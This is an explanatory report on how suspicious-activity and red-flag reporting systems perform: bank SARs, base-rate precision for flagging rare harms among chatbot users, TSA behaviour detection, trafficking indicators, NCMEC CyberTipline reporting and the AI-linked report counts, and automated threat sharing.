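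Takáts argued that American data fitted the model. In the years after 2001, fines rose and filings rose sharply, but prosecutors did not bring more money-laundering cases. He suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report to discourage unnecessary ones.

In 2018, the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, published a survey of 19 institutions. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts from their monitoring systems in a year and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the institutions that recorded follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4 percent of reports led to one.

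The 4 percent figure probably understates how often the police use SARs. A well-written narrative contains the names, dates and amounts, so a detective can use it without calling the bank. The figure also comes from an industry that would like to file fewer reports. On the other hand, an inquiry is far from a conviction, and some of the inquiries counted in the 4 percent must have led nowhere.

The tax agency's recent figures also fit the model. According to Anthony, SARs have become less valuable as a source of its investigations for four years in a row, while their number has kept rising. But the agency may have changed its priorities, and one falling percentage can't show which explanation is right.

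The model applies less well to investigators who already have a suspect, because it assumes they have to choose among reports they can't tell apart. The other 4.8 million reports in the database hardly slow down the detective who has the student's name. Analysts can also use key terms and narratives to sort reports, which the model leaves out. Over-reporting therefore mainly makes SARs less useful for starting cases, which is already the weaker of their two uses. It also puts more innocent people in the database, even if it doesn't hinder the detective.

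### Banks that did not look

TD Bank, by contrast, monitored too little. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit money laundering and to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act, and agreed to pay about $3 billion, including $1.3 billion to FinCEN. According to US authorities, between January 2018 and April 2024 the bank did not run automated monitoring on about 92 percent of its transactions by volume, worth some $18.3 trillion. Managers had kept the compliance budget flat while the bank grew.

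Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023. One of them gave branch employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. Some of the activity was obvious to branch staff, but those who noticed did not always get the bank to act. The bank's software was not checking most transactions.

Even well-chosen red flags from FinCEN could do little about this, because TD was not monitoring most of its transactions. The national count of SARs would not have shown the gap either, since a bank can file many reports on the activity it does monitor.

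More recently, Bank of America, the country's second-largest bank with about $2.7 trillion in assets, admitted wilful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act between January 2018 and July 2025 (FinCEN, *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty*, 2026). "Wilful" here includes reckless disregard, so the government did not have to show that the bank knew it was breaking the law. The bank was fined $1.2 billion (Meizlish, *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine*, 2026).

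These cases weaken the argument for cutting fines across the board. A bank saves money every year it fails to monitor, and TD wasn't fined until years later. Smaller penalties don't always work. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that UBS Financial Services received a $125 million penalty in August 2026, after paying $14.5 million in an earlier case. It might be better to keep large fines for banks that fail to monitor, and to penalize a bank less if it monitored properly but misjudged one customer.

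### What the reforms would change

American regulators have been moving roughly in that direction. When FinCEN (2025) published its guidance on SARs in October 2025, John Hurley, the Treasury official in charge of financial intelligence, said the reports should not end up "overwhelming the system with noise".

The guidance also addressed a defensive filing practice that had developed over 25 years. In October 2000, FinCEN suggested as a "general rule of thumb" that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Later guidance turned this into a timetable. If a bank detected the activity on day 0 and filed on day 30, the next review period ended on day 120 and the next report was due by day 150.

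FinCEN (2025) acknowledged that, over time, people came to read the suggestion as a requirement to review the account separately after every SAR. If the student's bank had kept the account open, it might have assigned an analyst to review it every three months. FinCEN now says that a bank doesn't need to do this if its ordinary monitoring is reasonably designed to detect new activity.

The guidance did not change the law, and it is too early to know its effect. FinCEN published it nine days after fiscal 2025 ended, so that year's 4.8 million SARs are a baseline. If banks were filing mainly out of caution, the next annual figure should fall. PYMNTS's *FinCEN Offers Relief to Banks on ‘Overwhelming’ SARs Filings* (2025) cites the law firm WilmerHale on a long-standing culture of "defensive documentation", and banks may keep such habits even after the guidance corrects their understanding of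 the rule.

The rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 goes further. It separates a bank's failure to set up a proper anti-money-laundering programme from a failure to carry one out. Regulators could still punish the first as they do now, but they could take major action over the second only if the failure were "significant or systemic", not isolated or technical. Bank regulators using powers delegated by FinCEN would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' written notice before taking significant supervisory action, and consider its views.

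FinCEN accepted in the proposal that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. That should weaken the incentive to over-report in Takáts's model, because a bank with a sound programme would have less to fear from one missed report. TD's failure to monitor most of its transactions would presumably still count as systemic. FinCEN also warned against "paper programs" that appear to satisfy the rule but don't catch anyone.

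The proposal's effect depends on how regulators interpret "significant", and a bank that has to guess may keep filing. The proposal also concerns programmes and doesn't change the legal test for filing a SAR. The higher dollar thresholds that Bessent has discussed would reduce the number of reports, but they would filter by transaction size rather than by the strength of the bank's suspicion.

The Federal Reserve did not join the April proposal but published a matching one in July. Comments on FinCEN's version closed on 9 June, and it was still a proposal in late October. Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, described a continuing debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. On 17 November, FDIC (2026) welcomed a further FinCEN proposal, on how banks verify customers' identities. K2 Integrity (2026), a consulting firm, notes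 that the April rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN finalizes it, so banks could not be working under it before December 2027. The guidance and the proposed rule are addressed to banks and their supervisors, and neither would require the police to record which reports they used.

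## How often will a red flag be wrong when misuse is rare?

A red flag for a very rare crime will usually be wrong, even if it is good at telling guilty people from innocent ones, because there are so many more innocent people. The police don't record which bank reports they used, so nobody can measure how often FinCEN's red flags are right. But simple arithmetic shows what to expect of any list.

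The base rate is the share of all users or transactions that involve the wrongdoing. A flag's sensitivity is the share of real cases it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. A false-positive rate of 0.1 percent means that the flag is wrong about one innocent person in a thousand, not that a flagged person is 99.9 percent likely to be guilty. When a very large number of innocent people are screened, that rate still produces many false flags.

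### One in a million

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September 2026. Suppose one in a million of them is planning serious harm, such as a shooting. Suppose also that a flag catches 90 percent of these people and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Human reviewers then check every flagged account and keep 95 percent of the real cases and 1 percent of the false ones. These rates are all invented, and those for the flag and the reviewers are probably generous.

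| Stage | Planning serious harm | Everyone else | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,200 | About 1.2 billion | 0.0001% |
| Flagged | 1,080 | About 1.2 million | 0.09% |
| Kept after review | 1,026 | About 12,000 | 8% |

If the company told the police about everyone the reviewers did not dismiss, officers would investigate about twelve innocent people for each person planning harm. They would also not hear about 174 of the 1,200 people planning harm, because the flag missed 120 and the reviewers dismissed another 54.

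At five minutes per account, reviewing 1.2 million flags would take 100,000 hours, or a full week's work for 2,500 people. Each reviewer would see a real case about once every two weeks, after dismissing roughly a thousand false ones. It seems unlikely that people could do this for long and still recognise 95 percent of the real cases.

Odds make the same calculation shorter. The likelihood ratio of a flag is its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate, here 0.90 / 0.001 = 900, so a planner is 900 times as likely as anyone else to trigger it. The rule is:

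posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds, before anyone looks at the flag, are about 1 to 1,000,000. Multiplying by 900 gives about 1 to 1,100. Multiplying that by the reviewers' likelihood ratio, 0.95 / 0.01 = 95, gives about 1 to 12, which is the 8 percent probability in the table.

The formula also shows that, for a rare crime, ruling out innocent explanations is much more useful than catching the last few guilty people. Catching every planner instead of 90 percent of them would raise a flag's likelihood ratio only from 900 to 1,000. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 percent would raise the ratio to 9,000 and the precision before review to 0.9 percent.

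The base rate matters just as much, and we know the least about it. Precision after review would be 46 percent if one user in 100,000 were planning harm, but below 1 percent if it were one in ten million. Even a company that knows its flag's error rates exactly can't work out the flag's precision without some idea of how common the crime is.

For the same reason, a flag that is useless for detecting mass violence may work well for fraud. If one user in a thousand were a fraudster, a flag with the same error rates would have a precision of 47 percent before anyone reviewed an account. An organisation can also raise the base rate by checking only a group in which the crime is more common, as a bank does when it applies its mule-account rules only to new accounts.

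### When a second flag adds nothing

The company could reduce false alarms by adding a second flag with the same error rates and investigating only people who trigger both. If the flags are independent, meaning that an innocent person who triggers one is no more likely than any other innocent person to trigger the other, about 1,200 innocent people and 972 planners would trigger both. Precision would rise to 45 percent without any human review.

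But flags are rarely independent. A novelist who asks a chatbot how a poison works will probably also ask how the police would detect it, because both questions come from the same plot. If 30 percent of the innocent people who trigger the first flag also trigger the second, 360,000 of them remain and precision is about 0.3 percent. The second flag's likelihood ratio falls from 900 to 3 (0.90 / 0.30), because its false-positive rate is now measured among people who have already triggered the first.

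A human reviewer who reads only the message that triggered the flag may make the same mistake as the software. If reviewers kept 10 percent of the false cases instead of 1 percent, precision after review would fall from 8 percent to 0.8 percent.

### Behaviour detection at American airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security checks at American airports, began testing a list of behavioural signs in 2003. It trained officers to recognise 94 signs of stress, fear and deception and to give passengers points for them under a scoring system. Officers watched the average passenger in the queue for less than 30 seconds. Passengers who scored enough points got a pat-down, a bag search and a casual-sounding interview, which together took about 13 minutes. The officers called the police if the score then passed a higher threshold, or if they found something like a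 forged document.

According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), TSA had about 3,000 of these officers at 176 airports by fiscal 2012 and had spent about $900 million on the programme since 2007. At the 49 airports GAO analysed, the officers picked out about 61,000 passengers in two years and called the police about 8,700 of them. The police arrested 365, or 0.6 percent of those picked out.

Even 0.6 percent overstates the programme's precision, because TSA set it up to find people who meant to attack aircraft, and its database listed no arrests for terrorism. The recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency. Officials said air marshals had forwarded 50 to 60 cases to other agencies to check for terrorist links. Those agencies rarely, if ever, told TSA what they found.

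GAO had already concluded in 2010 that TSA rolled the programme out nationally before validating it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent, hired a contractor to validate it afterwards. The contractor compared 23,265 passengers officers had chosen for their behaviour with 71,589 chosen at random. In 2011 it reported that the behavioural method was between 4 and 52 times more likely to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the measure. High-risk meant, for example, carrying forged documents or being arrested.

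GAO found several problems with this comparison:

- The officers knew which passengers came from which group, so they may have searched the random ones less carefully.
- Passengers chosen by behaviour started the search with a high score, while random ones started at or near zero. Both groups needed the same score before officers called the police, so the behavioural group was more likely to meet a police officer, and nobody can be arrested without meeting one.
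- Some of the random selection wasn't random. At one airport, officers called out a number that came into their heads, such as seven, and stopped the seventh passenger.
- TSA collected 61 percent of the random group's data between July and September, but only 33 percent of the behavioural group's, although the mix of travellers changes with the season.

Even a real ratio of 52 wouldn't have been enough to find terrorists. When the target is very rare, this ratio works almost exactly like a likelihood ratio. If one passenger in ten million were a terrorist, about one in 190,000 selected passengers would be one.

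The contractor also tested 41 of the signs separately and found that 14 were associated with at least one high-risk outcome. GAO repeated the analysis on the full data and found 18, but it also found 20 signs that were more common among passengers who turned out to be low-risk. Everyone in the data had already scored enough points to be picked out, though, so a passenger without a strong sign must have had several weak ones. This can make weak signs look uninformative, or even like signs of low risk. GAO thought the data were too unreliable to be conclusive, partly because officers could enter at most eight behaviours per passenger.

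Older research gave TSA little reason for optimism. GAO looked at four reviews covering more than 400 studies and found that people who rely on behaviour correctly judge whether someone is lying about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If they are equally accurate with liars and honest people, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2.

The officers didn't apply the list consistently either. Some referred 26 passengers per 160 hours of work and others referred none. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said officers could interpret some behaviours differently, and five said colleagues at their airport were picking people by race, national origin or appearance. GAO couldn't check this because the referral database had no field for race.

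GAO recommended that TSA limit the programme's funding until it had scientific evidence for the signs. DHS rejected this, saying that GAO had used different statistical techniques from the contractor's and reached misleading conclusions, and that laboratory research on lying did not carry over to airports. It also argued that officers were looking for fear and stress, not for lies or terrorists as such, and that removing one layer of security might weaken the others. GAO replied that it had first reproduced the contractor's analysis with the same techniques, and that TSA's own strategic plan described the purpose as finding people who intended harm. DHS's argument about layers was untested, since TSA had never compared behaviour detection with its other screening methods.

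TSA later cut the funding and shortened the list to 36 signs, citing 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found valid evidence in three of those sources, which together supported eight of the signs. Another 137 were things like news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Screeners were still using behaviour to choose passengers in 2019, when GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) recommended closer checks for unlawful profiling.

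Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended Quiet Skies, a separate TSA programme that selected travellers for extra scrutiny, in June 2025. She said it cost roughly $200 million a year and had not stopped a single attack, as the Washington Examiner reported. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because attacks on aircraft are so rare that years could pass without one whether or not the programme worked. Jim Harper of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made a better objection in Senate testimony. In *Counterterrorism Security Conundrums and the Demerits of Watch-Listing*, Harper (2025) argued that terrorism is a series of unique problems that look alike only in their potential effects. If he is right, past attackers may have too little in common for anyone to write a useful list.

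### Reporting possible terrorists

Local police, security guards and members of the public can also report possible preparations for terrorism. The Justice Department and other federal agencies set up the Nationwide Suspicious Activity Reporting Initiative in 2007 to collect these reports, which are also called SARs but are separate from the banks' system. Analysts compare each report with a list of sixteen categories. Some categories are crimes or threats, such as sabotage or cyberattacks. Others, including photography, surveillance and asking for information, are usually legal and need further investigation.

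The initiative cost much less than the airport programme, roughly $18 million from 2006 to 2012, not counting federal staff. GAO's *Information Sharing* (2013) found that the number of reports available to participants rose from 3,256 in January 2010 to 27,855 in October 2012. The FBI had opened more than 1,200 investigations from them, or about one for every 22 reports. Officials at the seven FBI task forces GAO interviewed didn't think the process had overloaded them with irrelevant information.

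But the FBI did not systematically track how many of those investigations led to arrests or convictions. DHS had judged 69 percent of a sample of 3,044 reports useful or potentially useful, based on whether a report met the criteria, identified a person or place, or described the incident in detail. A thorough report about a tourist photographing a dam would have rated well even if the tourist posed no threat.

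The Justice Department agreed with GAO's recommendations, including one to set a timetable for measuring results. Its officials had told GAO that prevention was hard to measure. They had made no demonstrable progress in the three years since another federal office first asked them for a plan.

DHS also paid for a test of the sixteen categories. Researchers working with START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, studied 351 terrorism cases from 1972 to 2013. START's *Validation of the Nationwide Suspicious Activity Reporting (SAR) Initiative* (2014) reports that 80 percent of the known preparatory behaviours in the larger group of 303 cases fitted one of the categories. Most of the rest were meetings, phone calls, emails and travel, which would be useless as red flags.

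In the other 48 cases, the researchers asked whether anyone could have noticed the behaviour. They counted 255 signs and classed 121 as observable. People had observed or reported 72, only 28 percent of all 255, even in cases where the researchers knew exactly what to look for. Among the observable signs, people noticed almost 90 percent of the criminal ones but only 45 percent of the legal ones.

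The test included no innocent people, so it can't show how many tourists photograph bridges for every terrorist who does. Gruenewald, Parkin and colleagues (2015) acknowledged in the full report of the same title that they could not assess whether the categories predict terrorism. They could only confirm that the list includes activities often seen in terrorism cases. That is a reasonable first step, but calling it "validation" overstates what the test showed. A later journal article, *Suspicious Preoperational Activities and Law Enforcement Interdiction of Terrorist Plots* (2019), again drew on a database of terrorism cases.

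### Signs of human trafficking

Lists of trafficking indicators appear in police guidance, charity campaigns and airport toilets. De Vries and Cockbain found in *Governing through Indicators* (2024) that many established lists have no empirical basis. The International Labour Organization, for instance, built its widely used list by asking experts until they reached a consensus. Other organisations copied and adapted such lists without saying where they came from.

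They cite a 2019 study of 430 online job advertisements aimed at Lithuanians who wanted to work abroad. It found that 98.4 percent contained at least one of the trafficking indicators published by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, most notably an offer of accommodation. If nearly all of these were ordinary jobs, even a list that caught every trafficker would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.02 (100 / 98.4). Finding an indicator would barely raise the probability that an advertisement came from a trafficker.

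This is hard to fix by collecting better data. Legal definitions of trafficking differ between countries, there are few prosecutions, and the cases that reach court reflect what the police chose to look for. Long hours, low pay and missing safety equipment are also common in bad jobs that involve no trafficking. De Vries and Cockbain point out that software trained on official records repeats their biases on a larger scale.

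Research on sexually exploited children in the United States shows why the choice of comparison group matters. Screening tools rely heavily on histories of abuse, neglect and running away. But when de Vries and colleagues studied minors who all had some such history, other signs of exploitation, including the young people's social contacts, were the most decisive. Most of the screening tools did not cover these signs.

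### How to test an indicator

A proper test starts with known cases other than those used to write the list. If a flag fires in 45 of 50 known cases, its sensitivity is probably between 78 and 97 percent. This range is wide, but it has little effect on precision when the crime is rare.

The innocent cases deserve much more of the effort, and testers need two groups of them. The first is a large random sample of ordinary users, to estimate the false-positive rate. If the flag fires on none of 3,000 innocent people, testers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.1 percent. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, they would need no false flags among about three million innocent people. Testers also have to check the people in the sample as far as they can, since a few may not be innocent.

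The comparison group should match the guilty cases as closely as possible in everything except guilt. For a flag about planned violence, that means crime novelists, security researchers and angry people who would never hurt anyone. GAO described a 2010 study of another country's behaviour-detection programme in which matching changed the result. Staff sent passengers chosen for their behaviour for further questioning more often than passengers chosen at random. When the researchers compared the first group with passengers who had similar physical attributes, the difference disappeared, and they concluded that the earlier result "was more the result of profiling".

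The reviewers should not know which cases the flag picked out. One adviser on the airport study suggested having some officers choose the passengers and others screen them without knowing how they were chosen. Two reviewers should also judge the same cases separately. If they often disagree, the wording of the flag is too vague. TSA planned a consistency check of this kind for 2014, seven years after it began the national rollout.

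Testing has to continue after release, because both criminals and honest users change their behavior. For each flag, someone has to record how often it fired and what investigators eventually found. Those records will be biased towards cases that were investigated, so a company should also check a random sample of the accounts it didn't flag. If one user in a thousand commits fraud and a flag catches 90 percent of them, a sample of 100,000 unflagged accounts should contain about ten missed fraudsters. If one user in a million is planning violence, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no missed planners, and the company would learn about most of its misses from the police or the news.

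## What happened when online platforms had to report child abuse material?

Technology companies in the United States have had a reporting system similar to the one for banks since the late 1990s. When an online platform learns of child sexual abuse material on its service, federal law requires it to report the material to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that gets about two-thirds of its income from the government, runs the CyberTipline. Like FinCEN, NCMEC receives reports from a whole industry, but it forwards them to the police, while FinCEN keeps them in a database that detectives search by name.

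The reports have led police to abused children and their abusers. But police receive far more reports than they can investigate, and many lack the facts needed to decide which to investigate first. Much of this is because of the law, which requires platforms to report apparent crimes they know about but lets them decide what to put in the reports. For constitutional reasons, it does not require them to look for these crimes. Facebook sent 17.8 million reports in 2023, Apple sent 267 and the messaging service Telegram sent none, according to *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024). The gap probably reflects how hard each company looked more than how much abuse material its users shared.

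### From a match to a detective

Suppose a man uploads an old abuse image to a cloud storage service. The service computes the file's fingerprint and finds it on a list of fingerprints of known abuse images, which may come from NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline. An employee may open the file to check it, or the software may send the report without anyone viewing the file. The service usually closes the man's account, and the law requires it to preserve the evidence for a set period.

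The report form has sections for the incident, the user, the victim and any files. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) lists the fields that help police rank reports. These fields include a high-priority flag, tags for memes, live-streaming, generative AI and sextortion (blackmail over sexual images), and a label that combines the child's apparent stage of development with the severity of the image.

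NCMEC's staff then try to work out where the user and the child are, for example from the internet address the file was uploaded from. If they trace the report to the United States, it often goes to one of 61 regional Internet Crimes Against Children task forces. A detective there reads it, decides whether it describes a crime, and may need several subpoenas to find out which police force should handle it. Searching the user's home and examining his devices requires warrants and often takes months.

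NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023, up from 1.1 million in 2014. More than 90 percent of the 2023 reports related to another country, and the American task forces received 908,762. The total fell to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC had begun to let platforms bundle reports of viral content, according to the advocacy group Fight the New Drug. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) records 21.3 million reports in 2025.

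### Known files and new ones

Resizing a picture is enough to stop an ordinary fingerprint from matching, so platforms also use perceptual fingerprints, such as those made by Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which change only slightly when the picture changes slightly. The software measures how much two fingerprints differ and reports a match if the difference is below a limit. Raising the limit catches more edited copies but also more harmless pictures whose fingerprints happen to be similar. An employee of a nonprofit told Grossman and colleagues about a company that switched PhotoDNA on and, within 90 minutes, had enough matches, many of them false, to keep its moderators busy for eight months.

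With a sensible limit, matching is still much more reliable than the alternatives, because a person has already confirmed that the original shows the abuse of a child and the software only has to recognise a copy. A former employee of one platform said that it added an image to its own list only after a member of staff had checked it. The platform was careful because a match would lock the user out of all its products.

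A classifier, software trained to recognise abuse in uncatalogued pictures, must distinguish a 17-year-old from a 22-year-old who looks 17, and a family's bath-time photo from one that a court would find sexual. Even experts disagree about some pictures. NCMEC told one platform that a meme it had repeatedly reported was not abuse material, but the platform kept reporting it. Text is even harder to classify because the same sentence can be a joke between football fans or a threat to a child.

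Classifier error rates are also difficult to measure. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that AI developers are generally not allowed to hold abuse images, and that there is no standard test set because the law forbids access to the data. Most developers therefore cannot test a classifier for abuse material on real examples without help from a hotline or the police, whereas a bank can test a mule-account rule on its own records.

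Matching only detects images that someone has already found. Many of them show children whom police identified years ago, and a match does not reveal whether the uploader is abusing anyone now. A newly generated AI image matches nothing until a person has confirmed it as abuse material and added its fingerprint to a list. The system's best red flag therefore misses the first copy of each new image, and AI makes new images easy to produce.

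### Why police could not rank the reports

Grossman and colleagues, most of them at the Stanford Internet Observatory, studied the system in 2023 and early 2024. They interviewed 66 people, including platform employees, NCMEC staff, police officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers, and spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters, where they watched an analyst process reports. About a quarter of the people they approached agreed to talk. The study may understate the problems, because most of the participating platforms already searched for abuse material and nearly all the American officers specialised in crimes against children.

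Its main finding was that of two almost identical reports, each describing one person who uploaded one image, one could lead nowhere while the other revealed that the uploader was abusing a child. An investigation that began with a single image led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son. One officer said many of his big cases came from reports with the lowest priority rating. A task force detective might be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, and officers chose among them by experience or by looking for names they recognized, such as those of registered sex offenders and local teachers.

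Estimates of the share of task-force reports that led to an arrest ranged from 5 to 7.6 percent. That seems much higher than the share for banks' suspicious activity reports, probably because possessing an abuse image is itself a crime, while making an odd series of payments is not. Nobody knew how much higher the share would be if police could investigate every report.

Platforms made reports harder to rank by leaving out information. Some gave the IP address from which a user had logged in but not the more useful one from which the file was uploaded. The form had no proper field for chat messages, so some companies attached them as files. If the company had not ticked a box labelled "File Viewed by Company", NCMEC could not open the attachment, and police generally wanted a warrant before opening it. Companies also neglected a "Potential Meme" box, so officers could spend time getting a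 warrant to look at a picture that thousands of people had shared as a sick joke or in outrage. By the time police asked follow-up questions, the platform had often deleted the evidence, because the law required it to keep the material for only 90 days. NCMEC classed only 49 percent of the 2022 reports as actionable.

According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, police needed the location of the offender and the victim, the time of the incident, and the file or chat itself, because the file's digital fingerprint alone is not enough. NCMEC explained much of this to new platforms by phone but hesitated to put it in writing, in case a court decided that NCMEC was directing private companies' searches. Platforms often lost the advice when the employee who had taken the call left. One platform asked NCMEC three times how to improve its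 reports and got no answer. The police rarely told platforms what became of their reports, just as they rarely tell banks what became of theirs.

Platforms, like banks, had a reason to report too much. A company that failed to report an image could face a fine of $300,000 if the image turned out to be illegal. An employee of a platform that was new to the system told the researchers, "It's best to over-report, that's what we think," and asked them whether that was right. *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reported that Meta's head of child safety policy gave much the same defence in March 2026 at a trial in New Mexico, where state officials had described many of the company's tips as "trash".

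### The owner of a hacked account

One officer described a case in which a platform reported an account that had shared abuse material. The report gave the dates of several password changes, and the officer guessed that somebody had hacked the account. But the platform had not said so, and he felt obliged to investigate the owner anyway. His guess turned out to be right, and the owner was innocent. The study does not name the platform or say how the investigation affected the owner.

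The officer wanted the platform to write that it thought the account might have been hacked, because he would then have felt able to put the report aside. The platform listed password changes in every report, so police could learn little from the dates alone. Several people at platforms disagreed with the officer's idea when researchers raised it with them. One, a former police officer, told colleagues to keep interpretation out of reports because a mistaken remark could come up in court and ruin a prosecution. Another worried about being blamed for a wrong guess.

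Another platform did include its own assessments, repeatedly reminding police to verify them, and officers found its reports exceptionally helpful. Including assessments seems the better practice. They serve the same purpose as the narrative in a bank's report, and they can clear someone as well as incriminate them.

### What changed after 2024

Congress passed the REPORT Act within weeks of the study's publication. The act extended the duty to report to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children, and NCMEC issued written guidelines on the new duties. According to *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024), the act also made platforms keep reported material for a year and eased some of the legal worries that had discouraged cloud companies from working with NCMEC. An industry group, the Tech Coalition, published a free guide to reporting.

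Platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC thinks the new figure more realistically reflects how many children are being trafficked online. It may be right, but a new legal duty to report would raise the count even if the number of victims stayed the same, and the signs of trafficking are among the least reliable studied. One platform employee called such reports "highly subjective". NCMEC did not say how many of the 105,877 reports led police to a child, which we would need to know to judge the new duty.

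Incomplete reports remain a problem. ThreatCluster, a news aggregator, says the Senate Judiciary Committee has been investigating eight companies, including Meta and Roblox, that sent about 17 million reports, many without essential details.

### One box for "Generative AI"

NCMEC began counting reports linked to generative AI in 2023, and in October of that year it gave platforms a way to mark files as AI-generated. It counted 4,700 AI-linked reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that there had been 485,000 in the first half of that year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet.

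Six months later, Bloomberg reporters found that Amazon's reports came from scanning data, mainly from the public web, before using it to train AI models. Amazon reported any file that matched the fingerprint of a known abuse image, and it had set a loose matching threshold to avoid missing anything. A spokesperson said none of the files was AI-generated, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), which carried the Bloomberg story.

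In April 2026, Amazon (2026) told the committee's chairman, Senator Chuck Grassley, that its fingerprint matching had been loose. Amazon had sent 1,098,047 reports from its training data in 2025. When people reviewed the files, they confirmed 4,376 as abuse material, and the company retracted the rest. The precision was 0.4 percent, even though fingerprint matching is the most reliable method available.

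The scan's error rate was not especially high. Amazon said it had checked billions of files, and if that means at least two billion, the software wrongly flagged at most one harmless file in roughly 1,800. But abuse images were so rare in the data that false matches far outnumbered real ones. Amazon's photo storage service also uses fingerprints, but its reviewers verify the matches, and it reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts that year.

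The training-data reports did not include the file, its digital fingerprint or its source. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said, "There's nothing then that can be done with those reports." Amazon replied that it lacked those details because of how it obtained the data. But it later found web addresses for some of the confirmed images and gave them to NCMEC, so the original reports could have included at least some of the missing information.

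Riana Pfefferkorn, a co-author of the Stanford study, thought the form was also to blame. NCMEC's instructions say that the "Generative AI" mark means a file is believed to be AI-generated, but her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explained that companies also used it for known images in training data, written requests to a chatbot and attempts to upload abuse images as part of a prompt. NCMEC had known this for at least a year. It replied that it was rebuilding the system to allow clearer categories, which would take several years, but that reports would still be only as good as the information companies chose to give. Amazon could have cleared up the confusion with one sentence, and a form with separate boxes would have prompted it to.

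Meanwhile the mistake spread. The New York Times had corrected its story after a day to say that the total included attempts to create material, but Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the correction still did not describe what Amazon had sent. A press release for a Senate bill cited the supposed surge. In a paper for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, Kale and colleagues still described more than 440,000 reports from that half-year as reports of AI-generated material.

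NCMEC first put the 2025 total at 1.5 million reports, of which 1.1 million came from Amazon. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now gives more than 400,000, roughly the number left after subtracting Amazon's training-data reports.

| What the 2025 reports involved | Number |
|---|---|
| Use of AI to alter or engage with an abuse file, without a text prompt | 145,000+ |
| Attempts to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
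| Abuse material in training data | 12,000+ |
| Generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| Role of AI unclear | 200,000+ |

So NCMEC can't tell what the AI did in about half of the reports. Companies also failed to mark much of the AI-generated material they reported. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in the reports, while the companies had labelled only about 11,000. The box produced a huge overcount at one company and a large undercount across the industry, and these errors don't cancel out because they involve different files.

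The growth is harder to measure than the totals suggest. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* cites Childlight, a child-safety institute, which calculated that reports have risen by more than 8,400 percent since 2023 but warned that reporting practices can make the increase look like a surge in abuse material. The 2024 figure may also include some of the 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI division filed that year, in which case the later rise was steeper than the totals show.

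Other evidence does point to a real increase. IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with AI-generated material in 2024 and 2025. In many cases, the offender had access to the child. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that police had arrested several people for making abuse images with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, in some cases because Musk's social network X had reported them to NCMEC.

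## What have security teams learned from sharing threat data automatically?

Automatic sharing works well for the simplest red flags, such as a file's fingerprint, but attackers can change those in minutes. It also depends on companies choosing to contribute, and the main American programme lost more than half its participants within two years.

Security companies solved the kind of ambiguity found in the CyberTipline's "Generative AI" box by agreeing on a format in which every field has a fixed meaning.

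### One record and its journey

Suppose a hospital employee opens an invoice attached to an email, and the file installs malicious software. The hospital's security team removes it and wants to warn other hospitals. If the team warns them by email, someone at each hospital has to read the message and copy the file's fingerprint into the security software. Staff can do this for one warning a week but not for thousands a day.

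STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a format for such warnings that software can read directly. The industry standards body that maintains it last corrected it in April 2025, in OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025). A simplified record for the invoice might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| type | indicator | The record describes something to look for |
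| created_by_ref | identity--7c1f… | A code that stands for the hospital |
| name | Fake invoice | A label for human readers |
| indicator_types | malicious-activity | What a match suggests |
| pattern | [file:hashes.'SHA-256' = '9e41…'] | Look for any file with this fingerprint |
| valid_from | 2026-11-02 | The date from which the indicator applies |
| confidence | 90 | How sure the hospital is, from 0 to 100 |

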